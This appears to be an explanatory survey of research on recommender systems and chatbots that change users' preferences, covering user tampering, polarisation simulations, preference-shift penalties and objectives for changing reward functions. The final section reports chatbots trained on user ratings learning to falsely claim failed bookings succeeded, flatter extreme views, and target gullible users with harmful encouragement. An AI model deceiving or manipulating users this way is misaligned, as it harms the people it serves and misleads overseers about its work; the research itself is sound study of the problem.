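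## A simulated recommender that polarised its users

In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, so a recommender that only served their tastes also changed those tastes. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated users who change only when they see articles they seldom click on, so serving users and changing them require different articles. Their recommender learned to show the seldom-clicked articles anyway, and then got more clicks from the changed users. They called this user tampering, which means changing a person's opinions or interests to get higher reward later.

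### The causal diagram

In a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, the state must record how recent recommendations performed, such as the clicks in each category over the past day. Without that record, the system could not learn to plan ahead. The system picks an article, the user's response updates the record, and the system earns a reward if the record shows a new click.

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that this description leaves out the user's preferences, opinions and interests. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a media platform. It has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so something outside the record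 must affect the next click.

They add this hidden variable to a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. One arrow runs from the user's interests to the next click. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since what people read affects what they care about. Together the arrows form a path:

recommendation now → user's later interests → later click → later reward

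The path shows that the system can affect its reward by affecting the user's interests. It has a reason to do so only if some particular change would raise the expected reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering "learnable" when both conditions hold. Engineers can't remove the path by redesigning the record, because the part of the record that depends on the user's interests is what lets the system plan ahead.

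A system may have this opportunity and never learn to use it, so they define *exploiting* user tampering separately. Let π be the learned policy, meaning the system's rule for choosing an article in each state. Let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. The system exploits user tampering if π and π′ choose different articles in at least one state.

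Neither definition mentions harm. If a music app learned to play some jazz early on because many listeners come to love it and then listen for longer, it would also be exploiting user tampering.

### Why the user is part of the environment

Computer scientists had already studied a problem with a similar name, reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by changing the rule that computes it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each tidy room and can edit its own software. It could rewrite the rule to award a million points for standing still. One remedy is to make the robot evaluate every plan by its current rule. Standing still in untidy rooms earns nothing under that rule, so the robot has no reason to change the rule.

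Evans and Kasirzadeh treat a user's tastes as part of the recommender's environment, not its scoring rule, even though the user decides which articles earn points. In their simulation the rule is one point per click, and it stays the same when a user becomes more partisan. Only the user's chance of clicking changes. A recommender that judged its plans by the present rule would still give higher scores to plans that make the user more partisan, because they produce more clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore conclude that remedies for reward tampering don't work for this problem.

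A closer equivalent would hold the user fixed instead of the rule. Farquhar and colleagues could do this in their scoring because they had written the simulated users themselves. A company sees only behaviour, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that different interests can produce the same behaviour.

Rewarding another kind of engagement doesn't remove the path either, since a user's interests also affect how long they spend reading. The 2021 version of the paper concluded that a recommender built solely with reinforcement learning must be either unsafe or "almost certainly commercially unviable". The 2023 revision instead calls for "significant caution" until someone finds a workable protection. It suggests combining several models and letting only those that represent other parties, such as content creators, plan ahead. The model representing the user would be myopic, so an outer loop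 like the one Krueger and colleagues tested might still expose the incentive.

### Thirty recommendations to five users

In each episode of the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns a point if the user clicks. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. A user is simply a set of three probabilities of clicking:

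| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Users change only when the recommender shows them an article from the opposing side. Each time it shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles grows by between 1% and 10% of its current value (5.5% on average), whether or not the user clicks on the article shown. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles when shown left-wing ones. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped the probabilities at 0.75 because it seemed unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side. No article changes the centrist, and no user gets bored or leaves.

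The recommender used Q-learning, which Krueger and colleagues had used in one of their cooperation tests, but with a long horizon. Each training episode paired it with one of the five users at random. Its only inputs were how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on, so it had to infer the user's type.

Evans and Kasirzadeh then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, the recommender showed the two left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed how each user responded. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they clicked on only one in ten. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with users who were absent from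 its training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of anything else.

The recommender showed the centrist articles roughly in line with this user's initial tastes. Evans and Kasirzadeh take this as further evidence that it had learned whom it could influence, since trying to polarise the centrist would only have wasted recommendations.

The second phase resembles the behaviour that reallyeli had proposed looking for in reply to Freitas-Groff. Evans and Kasirzadeh inferred the exploitation from the learned policy, whereas the definition of exploiting requires a comparison with a second recommender trained on users who never change. Some of the right-wing articles may also have served to check which side the user was on. But if changing left-wing users didn't increase its reward, the recommender would hardly spend a quarter of the episode showing them articles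 they mostly ignore.

### How much the polarising earned

For the strong left user, 30 left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing articles first would raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones to about 0.4 × 1.055⁸ = 0.614. The expected total would then be

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.614 = 14.3

A recommender that knew the user from the start would therefore gain 2.3 clicks by polarising them. The learned policy had to find out who the user was, which took about seven recommendations. For the other 23, the expected clicks are approximately

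serving present tastes: 23 × 0.4 = 9.2

polarising first: 8 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.614 = 10.0

The gain is now less than one click, which helps to explain why a much simpler policy, used by Evans and Kasirzadeh as a baseline, earned a total reward similar to that of the learned policy. This baseline picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever had the best click rate so far.

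Evans and Kasirzadeh find this troubling because Q-learning produced a policy that polarised users each time they retrained it, even though a simpler policy not aimed at polarising anyone earned nearly as much. One could also find it reassuring, since a company that used the simpler policy would give up very little.

However, the baseline also polarised users by accident, which earned it some of its reward. On average, 3.3 of its ten random articles came from the opposing side, enough to raise the strong left user's probability from 0.4 to about 0.48. The reassuring reading also depends on the episodes being short. In the simulation, users who have been polarised stay polarised, so each further recommendation adds about 0.21 clicks to the advantage of polarising first over serving current tastes. Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest longer episodes for future work.

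The experiment also used plain Q-learning, an algorithm that was likely to find the polarising strategy if it increased reward. Plain Q-learning provably approaches the best policy when the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, although that condition was not met here because the users' interests were hidden. Industrial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, which relies on a neural network and may settle on a policy that is good but not the best. The experiment is therefore better evidence that polarising users increases reward under these rules than that a large commercial system would learn to do it.

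### Whether opposing views harden people

The rule that opposing articles harden users' views is loosely based on a Twitter experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side.

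Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points in a conservative direction on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimate for those who could answer every question about the tweets was 0.60, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats moved 0.02 points in a liberal direction, which could easily have been chance. The experiment therefore supports the simulation's rule for right-wing users but not for left-wing users, although the simulation applies it equally to both.

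For the recommender to benefit, people with hardened views must also click more on articles from their own side. Bail and colleagues measured agreement with policy statements, not clicks, and the effect they found was small. An offer of about 720 retweets moved Republicans by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas eight articles raise a simulated user's probability of clicking by about half. The units differ, but the simulated users seem unusually easy to change.

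Bail and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings, and they could not identify its cause. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find such backfire, though none of those described here repeats the Twitter experiment exactly. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that news from the opposing side on Facebook made people less hostile to the other party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. This might explain the difference, since news reports may provoke people less than politicians do. However,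 the Twitter accounts also retweeted media organisations.

Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, designed an experiment that should reveal backfire if it is common. Over 12 days, they asked American liberals to read six political articles on far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read six on far-left sites such as Mother Jones. Compared with a control group, the readers' views on five issues became no more extreme. The researchers had predicted that people with strong political identities would become more extreme, but they didn't. Those who followed the instructions most closely became more moderate on gun control. For five of the six sites, more than half of the readers' written reactions were neutral or positive, which suggests that many people don't focus on arguing with what they read. Six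 articles is much less exposure than a month of tweets, as Casas and colleagues acknowledge.

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, used a far longer treatment. Their experiment, with 4,720 participants, assigned people in Türkiye to follow news outlets for seven months. Government supporters who followed opposition outlets came to like the ruling party less, and opponents who followed pro-government outlets came to like it more. After four months, those opponents felt somewhat more negative about the party than before, but this had reversed by the end. A shorter experiment could therefore have recorded a temporary backfire.

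*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* tested a change closer to the kind a recommender makes. During the 2020 American election, the researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were.

These experiments suggest that backfire is uncommon, but they don't rule it out for particular people or messages. A personalised recommender could still exploit a rare effect by learning which users respond, though the strategy would work on fewer people and be harder to discover.

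### Other rules for how users change

Evans and Kasirzadeh say they wanted an environment with some causal effect that a learner could use, not an accurate simulation of polarisation. If opposing articles made people more moderate, or did nothing, the second phase would lose clicks without gaining any later, and a recommender trained on such users would presumably not learn that phase.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built a more detailed simulation for a master's thesis. In the opinion model it draws on, people move towards opinions close to their own and away from distant ones. The simulated users can also leave the platform. Sparr rewarded some recommenders for polarising users and others for depolarising them, to study what would happen if a platform's owner wanted to manipulate people. Sparr states that the aim is not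 to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with present methods.

In the model described in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), exposure to more varied opinions reduces division when people mostly move towards the views they encounter, but increases polarisation when they mostly move away from them.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models users whose opinions move towards the content they see. A recommender that maximises engagement shows them content they already agree with, and slight leanings grow into extreme opinions. In this model, polarising users never reduces clicks, so a myopic recommender would do it too, as in reallyeli's simpler explanation of extreme feeds.

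## Attempts to define which preference changes are unwanted

Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of user tampering covers a music app that leads its listeners to love jazz as well as a feed that polarises its readers, so a ban on tampering would rule out both. A recommender that kept everybody's preferences fixed would also be interfering, because tastes change even without software. Engineers who want to prevent harmful changes therefore have to decide which changes are harmful, or at least which ones look suspicious.

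In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed comparing the change a recommender causes in a user's preferences with the natural preference shift, which is how those preferences would have changed without the system's influence. They wanted companies to make this comparison before deployment, which requires predicting what users would come to want under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

### Forecasting preferences from past choices

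A company's records show which items each user saw and which they chose, but not what they wanted. To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value depends on the user's current preferences and β measures how reliably the user picks the more valuable item. Offered one item worth 1 and another worth 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

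The forecast works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the records. From everything a user has seen and chosen so far, it estimates the user's current preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what people actually chose.
2. Take a user's record and let the new recommender pick the next list of items. Use the network and the choice rule to simulate what the user would choose from it.
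3. Add the simulated choice to the record and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences.

The network has no direct data on preferences, so it can't distinguish between two sets of preferences that would lead to the same choices. A new recommender may also put users in situations that the old records don't cover. Carroll and colleagues hope that real companies' records, which come from many different recommenders, would reduce this second problem. They also point out that existing users have already been through years of recommendations. To estimate how a new recommender would have affected these users from the beginning, they trained further networks that first estimate a user's initial preferences. These forecasts were somewhat less accurate.

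The natural shift is harder to define. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would base it on how people's preferences would develop if they had access to all content and could take it all in. No such people exist, so the researchers instead use a recommender that picks items at random, which at least has no goal.

They then score each item a user chooses against the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the same user would have had under the random recommender. If a feed turns a gardener into a football fan, the football videos score well on the first measure but badly on the second, and probably on the third. Training on the sum of the three scores penalises a recommender for changing people's preferences in ways they would not have changed by themselves.

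### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them and −1 if it points the opposite way. The users' preferences start near 130° and drift towards whatever the users expect to see in their feed. They expect future feeds to resemble the current one.

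Carroll and colleagues also built in two regions where users choose more predictably, with β peaking at 1 around 80° and at 4 around 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it benefits from moving people to 270°. They say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on that incentive. Because the regions were built in, the simulation can't show that real people have them.

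| Training | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced more engagement than myopic training (7.49 against 5.71) but scored lower when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). A score near zero means that the items these users ended up choosing had almost no net value under their initial preferences. The long-horizon recommender concentrated users in the more predictable region, while users of the random recommender mostly drifted the other way, towards 80°.

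The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The gain is less impressive because the researchers trained the recommender to maximise the same sum they used to judge it. The 30% drop in engagement is more informative. It left engagement at 5.28, lower than the ordinary myopic recommender achieved, so a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty.

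These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users work. A real company would have only its forecasting model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on that model instead, the penalised one still did far better on the combined score, 15.52 to 3.36. Scoring with the model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score by initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. This kind of error is bad in a safety check because it made the recommender that changed people's preferences most look better than it was.

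### Feedback loops that need no incentive

The myopic recommender also pushed users towards the predictable region, but less strongly, even though its training did not reward later engagement. Earlier simulations had shown that a feedback loop can narrow what people watch, or what they like, even when the recommender has no incentive to cause this.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chooses items based on how much they expect to like them and how high they are on the list of recommendations. The tenth item gets about 16% of the weight of the first, so a user picks it over the first only if they expect to like it more than six times as much. The system then treats these choices as evidence of taste, and its next version puts similar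 items at the top.

The study paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. It compared this overlap with what perfect recommendations would produce. When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above that level and then fell back. When it was retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing for all four realistic methods tested. Users whose choices became more alike also tended to get less value from them. Someone who saw only the records of users' choices might conclude that tastes had converged, although nobody's tastes had changed.

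*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also models tastes as changing. A user's interest in an item typically rises after a click and falls if the user ignores it, though in the simulation the size and direction of the effect varied between items. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed five items out of 100. One recommender knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested the user most. Although it did no planning, interests moved away from their starting point faster than under two recommenders that had to learn them. Better accuracy made the problem worse, as in Farquhar and colleagues' runs of the news simulation.

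Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but more slowly. For a rough estimate of the difference using the paper's formulas, suppose each appearance of an item changes the user's interest in it by the same amount, d, always in the same direction. If the same five items appear at every step, the distance from the user's original interests grows by √5 × d ≈ 2.2d a step. If all 100 items take turns, each appears once every 20 steps, and the distance grows by √100 × d/20 = 0.5d a step. Random recommendations therefore change interests about four and a half times more slowly, but the drift continues indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items could stop it, since no single item then appears often enough.

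A random recommender can itself polarise people, which is a problem for anyone who uses one to represent natural change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes a model by Hązła and colleagues in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If everyone sees the same randomly chosen items, the population almost surely splits into two camps. If people behave this way, a company could polarise its users and still pass a test based on natural shifts. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind Carroll and colleagues' penalty promising but the execution lacking, singling out the random baseline. People without a recommender also don't see random items, because they search or ask their friends.

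*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* proposes keeping preferences where they started. Its method works in Hązła and colleagues' model if the catalogue is varied enough, because the recommender can mix items so that their effects on preferences roughly cancel out. However, keeping preferences fixed would stop someone from coming to love a new kind of music, and if Hayek was right that people learn nearly all their wants, it would prevent much of that learning. Carroll and colleagues didn't want a system that actively kept preferences static either, which is one reason they combined several scores.

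### Reward functions that change with the person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) assumed that a designer knows exactly what a person wants in every state of mind and how the system's actions would change those wants, and asked what the system should do.

Standard training uses one fixed reward function. The 2024 paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, written R_θ(s, a, s′). Each gives how highly a person in cognitive state θ rates the system's taking action a in situation s, with s′ as the result. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so they can change how the same person rates the same event. The cognitive state includes anything that affects these ratings, such as beliefs and moods, so the model counts as preference changes some changes that most people wouldn't describe that way.

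In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Bob the conspiracy theorist rates them at 100 and −100 respectively. One possible objective for the system is the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at the start of that step.

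| Steps counted | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Over one or two steps, the system does better by leaving Bob alone, but over three or more it does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use this kind of total, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

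Bob's original and converted selves disagree about the whole plan as well as about single steps. The original Bob would rate three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and the converted Bob would rate them at 300, so neither would give the total of 100 shown in the table. Each would also want his current preference followed even if it later changed.

### When a longer horizon helps

Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a whole class of cases. Suppose a person starts in state θ and the system can, at some point, take an action that moves them permanently to state θ′, with no chance involved in what happens. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run, again using the person's ratings at the time. If there is a policy π for which

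r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. Here s′ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

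As with the feed that turned a user into a partisan, the system takes a loss once to change someone but gains at every later step. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, since he can change back, but the same reasoning does.

The theorem applies to good changes in preference as well as bad ones. Someone who learns to play the piano may get more from every later hour of music, so a tutor that plans far enough ahead has the same incentive to teach them. The theorem shows only that an incentive exists, not that any system would act on it.

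Shorter horizons can be less safe, and Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary video gives a reward of 2, while a clickbait video gives 3 but destroys the user's trust, so that every later video gives 1. A myopic system shows clickbait, because 3 is more than 2. A system that looks two steps ahead shows the ordinary video first, because an ordinary video followed by clickbait gives 2 + 3 = 5, while starting with clickbait gives 3 + 1 = 4. If it makes a new plan after every step, it makes the same choice each time and never shows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

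Shortening the horizon discourages slow influence that sacrifices early reward, but it also makes the optimiser ignore damage that would reduce later reward. Which effect matters more depends on the application, so a designer can't remove every incentive to influence people just by choosing the right horizon.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues next compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. They measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing, instead of the random recommender they used in their 2022 work. They accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a feed.

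A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps distinguish the objectives. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
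| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob if the horizon is at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Keeps people as they were, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
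| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter the natural course of their preferences | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Shows clickbait, and gives up the benefits of planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person |
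| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward fails most plainly. If the system converts Bob in a single step, the converted Bob rates that step at 100, whereas the unconverted Bob rates doing nothing at 10. The system therefore scores higher by changing the preferences used to evaluate it. Real-time reward has a milder form of the same problem, because it still counts the original Bob's objection to the first step.

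Initial reward removes the incentive to convert Bob, because his original preferences determine the reward at every step. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may just say he wants more. A system can also change a person without gaining anything from the change itself. It makes Derek a poet because he originally wanted that, and his dislike of the life once he is a poet doesn't affect the reward.

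ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is meant to allow influence that nobody could reasonably object to. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The advantage over adding up ratings is that this doesn't require weighing the original Bob's −100 against the converted Bob's 100. But each new version of a person adds another veto. In Bob's case, the system does nothing because the original Bob vetoes any conspiracy theories.

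That seems right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and would want to be nudged even when tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana but with the original Bob. No rule based only on the ratings and how they change can support both judgments, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

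Carroll and colleagues accept that a good description of the two cases would include whatever makes them different, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. But they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information for a system that deals with people's hobbies, politics and travel plans. Their examples are also very small, and show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve.

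### Preferences about preferences

A natural way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's is to ask what each of them wants to want. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got him to like mushrooms would change his preferences with his approval, while one that steered him away from them could leave him stuck with a dislike he doesn't want.

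People also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, which happens without their permission. They suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item is likely to affect them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred from their viewing, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether the inference is right.

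Such a warning is useful only if the forecast behind it is accurate. Film ratings describe a film's content, but the recommender would have to predict how the film will affect a particular viewer. Carroll and colleagues tackled this prediction problem in 2022 with simulated users. Few people would want to read a warning before every short video, and a gradual change might come from hundreds of videos, none of which would need a warning by itself.

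Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the more basic objection that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full approval. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness may change even that. They say it is an open question how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

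Bob's meta-preferences change along with his preferences. Before his conversion he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, and afterwards he doesn't want to stop being one, so someone still has to decide when to ask him. Asking beforehand is a sensible default for Bob, but it would let Diana decide while tired whether she should exercise, unless she already wishes she were the kind of person who does. In that case meta-preferences do help, because they reveal a conflict that her ratings alone don't show.

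### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

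- **Inner coherence:** it should not set people's short-term wants against their goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

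Kanwal and Tran also call these constraints meta-preferences, but designers choose them on the user's behalf, whereas Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences are the user's own.

Some of the constraints rule out changes that others would allow. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's judgement at the end of the period, like the final reward in the earlier table, so it would allow Bob's conversion. Epistemic integrity should rule that out, provided that the conspiracy theories are false and the system can tell. But it would not apply if a feed turned a gardener into a football fan, since neither taste is a factual mistake. Bounded influence would be the main safeguard against that change.

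Kanwal and Tran define the influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E_π[θₜ] is the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π, E_π₀[θₜ] is the same under a baseline policy π₀, and d is a measure of distance. Each Δ(t) has to stay below one limit and their sum below another. As written, this has a loophole. Suppose political opinions run from −1 to 1, and the baseline would leave someone at 0. A policy that pushes the person to −1 or to 1 with equal probability leaves their expected opinion at 0, so Δ(t) is zero, although the person is certain to end up at an extreme. Comparing the full range of outcomes instead of the averages would close the loophole, and the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines influence in that way.

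The framework leaves the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, since a good tutor changes what students care about. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails people whose preferences are already on a harmful course. In addiction, for example, protecting a person's agency may require changing what they want.

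## Chatbots trained on user approval

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to book her a flight to New York, and the booking fails. She will rate the reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The chatbot could admit the failure but praise her so warmly that she gives it a thumbs-up anyway. It could tell her it has booked the flight. Or it could persuade her she would rather stay at home.

Praise exploits a weakness the user already has, false confirmation deceives her, and only persuasion changes what she wants. A count of thumbs-up ratings does not distinguish between them. Praise and lies raise the rating of the reply that contains them, so a myopic system, which optimises only the immediate rating, can learn them. Changing what a user wants usually raises later ratings instead, so learning to do it usually requires training that rewards the system for those later ratings.

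Companies usually build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to produce answers that earn a high reward. They have often based that reward on paid annotators' judgements. Ratings from ordinary users cost nothing and show whether customers are satisfied, so companies have commercial reasons to train on them too.

### Simulated users and simulated ratings

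Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could teach. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated three steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the chatbot's replies.
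3. Training makes replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and replies that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

They used four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned | How this won the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers | Exploited an existing weakness |
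| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Exploited an existing weakness |
| Help with a booking that fails | Any reply that didn't mention the failure | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking | Deceived the user, or changed what the user wanted |
| Advice on a risky step | A user who takes the step and enjoys it | To play down the dangers so that more users took it | Changed what the user chose |

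The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The therapy-style and political conversations ended after one reply, so the chatbot could gain nothing in them by changing the user. It learned to serve wishes and opinions users already had.

The other two kinds of conversation had a second turn. In some of the booking conversations, the chatbot asked whether the user was sure about travelling in such weather. This comes close to making a preference easier to satisfy, because the chatbot could not supply a flight but could leave the user content without one. However, the change was small, as it concerned only one trip, and a language model played the user.

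In the advice conversations, the chatbot was also rewarded for changing the user, but only because Williams and colleagues had users who took the harmful step enjoy a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. They call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than it did with one or two steps. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want.

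### Targeting 2% of users

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population in which only some users would. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It could also recognise them from other clues, without being told that they were gullible.

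Some invented numbers show why training finds this strategy. Suppose dependent users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to sound advice 30% of the time, while other users do so 10% and 80% of the time. The expected share of thumbs-up ratings is then

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.790

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

encouragement for dependent users only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802

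Targeting raises the average by only 1.2 percentage points, which would be hard to notice on a company's dashboard, but the gain in conversations with dependent users is 60 points. The chatbot's rating also arrives immediately, whereas a recommender that turns a user into a partisan gains only from later clicks.

Chatbots have more opportunity to target users than paid annotators. The model is usually given no details about the annotator who will judge its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves, and many chatbots now store that information.

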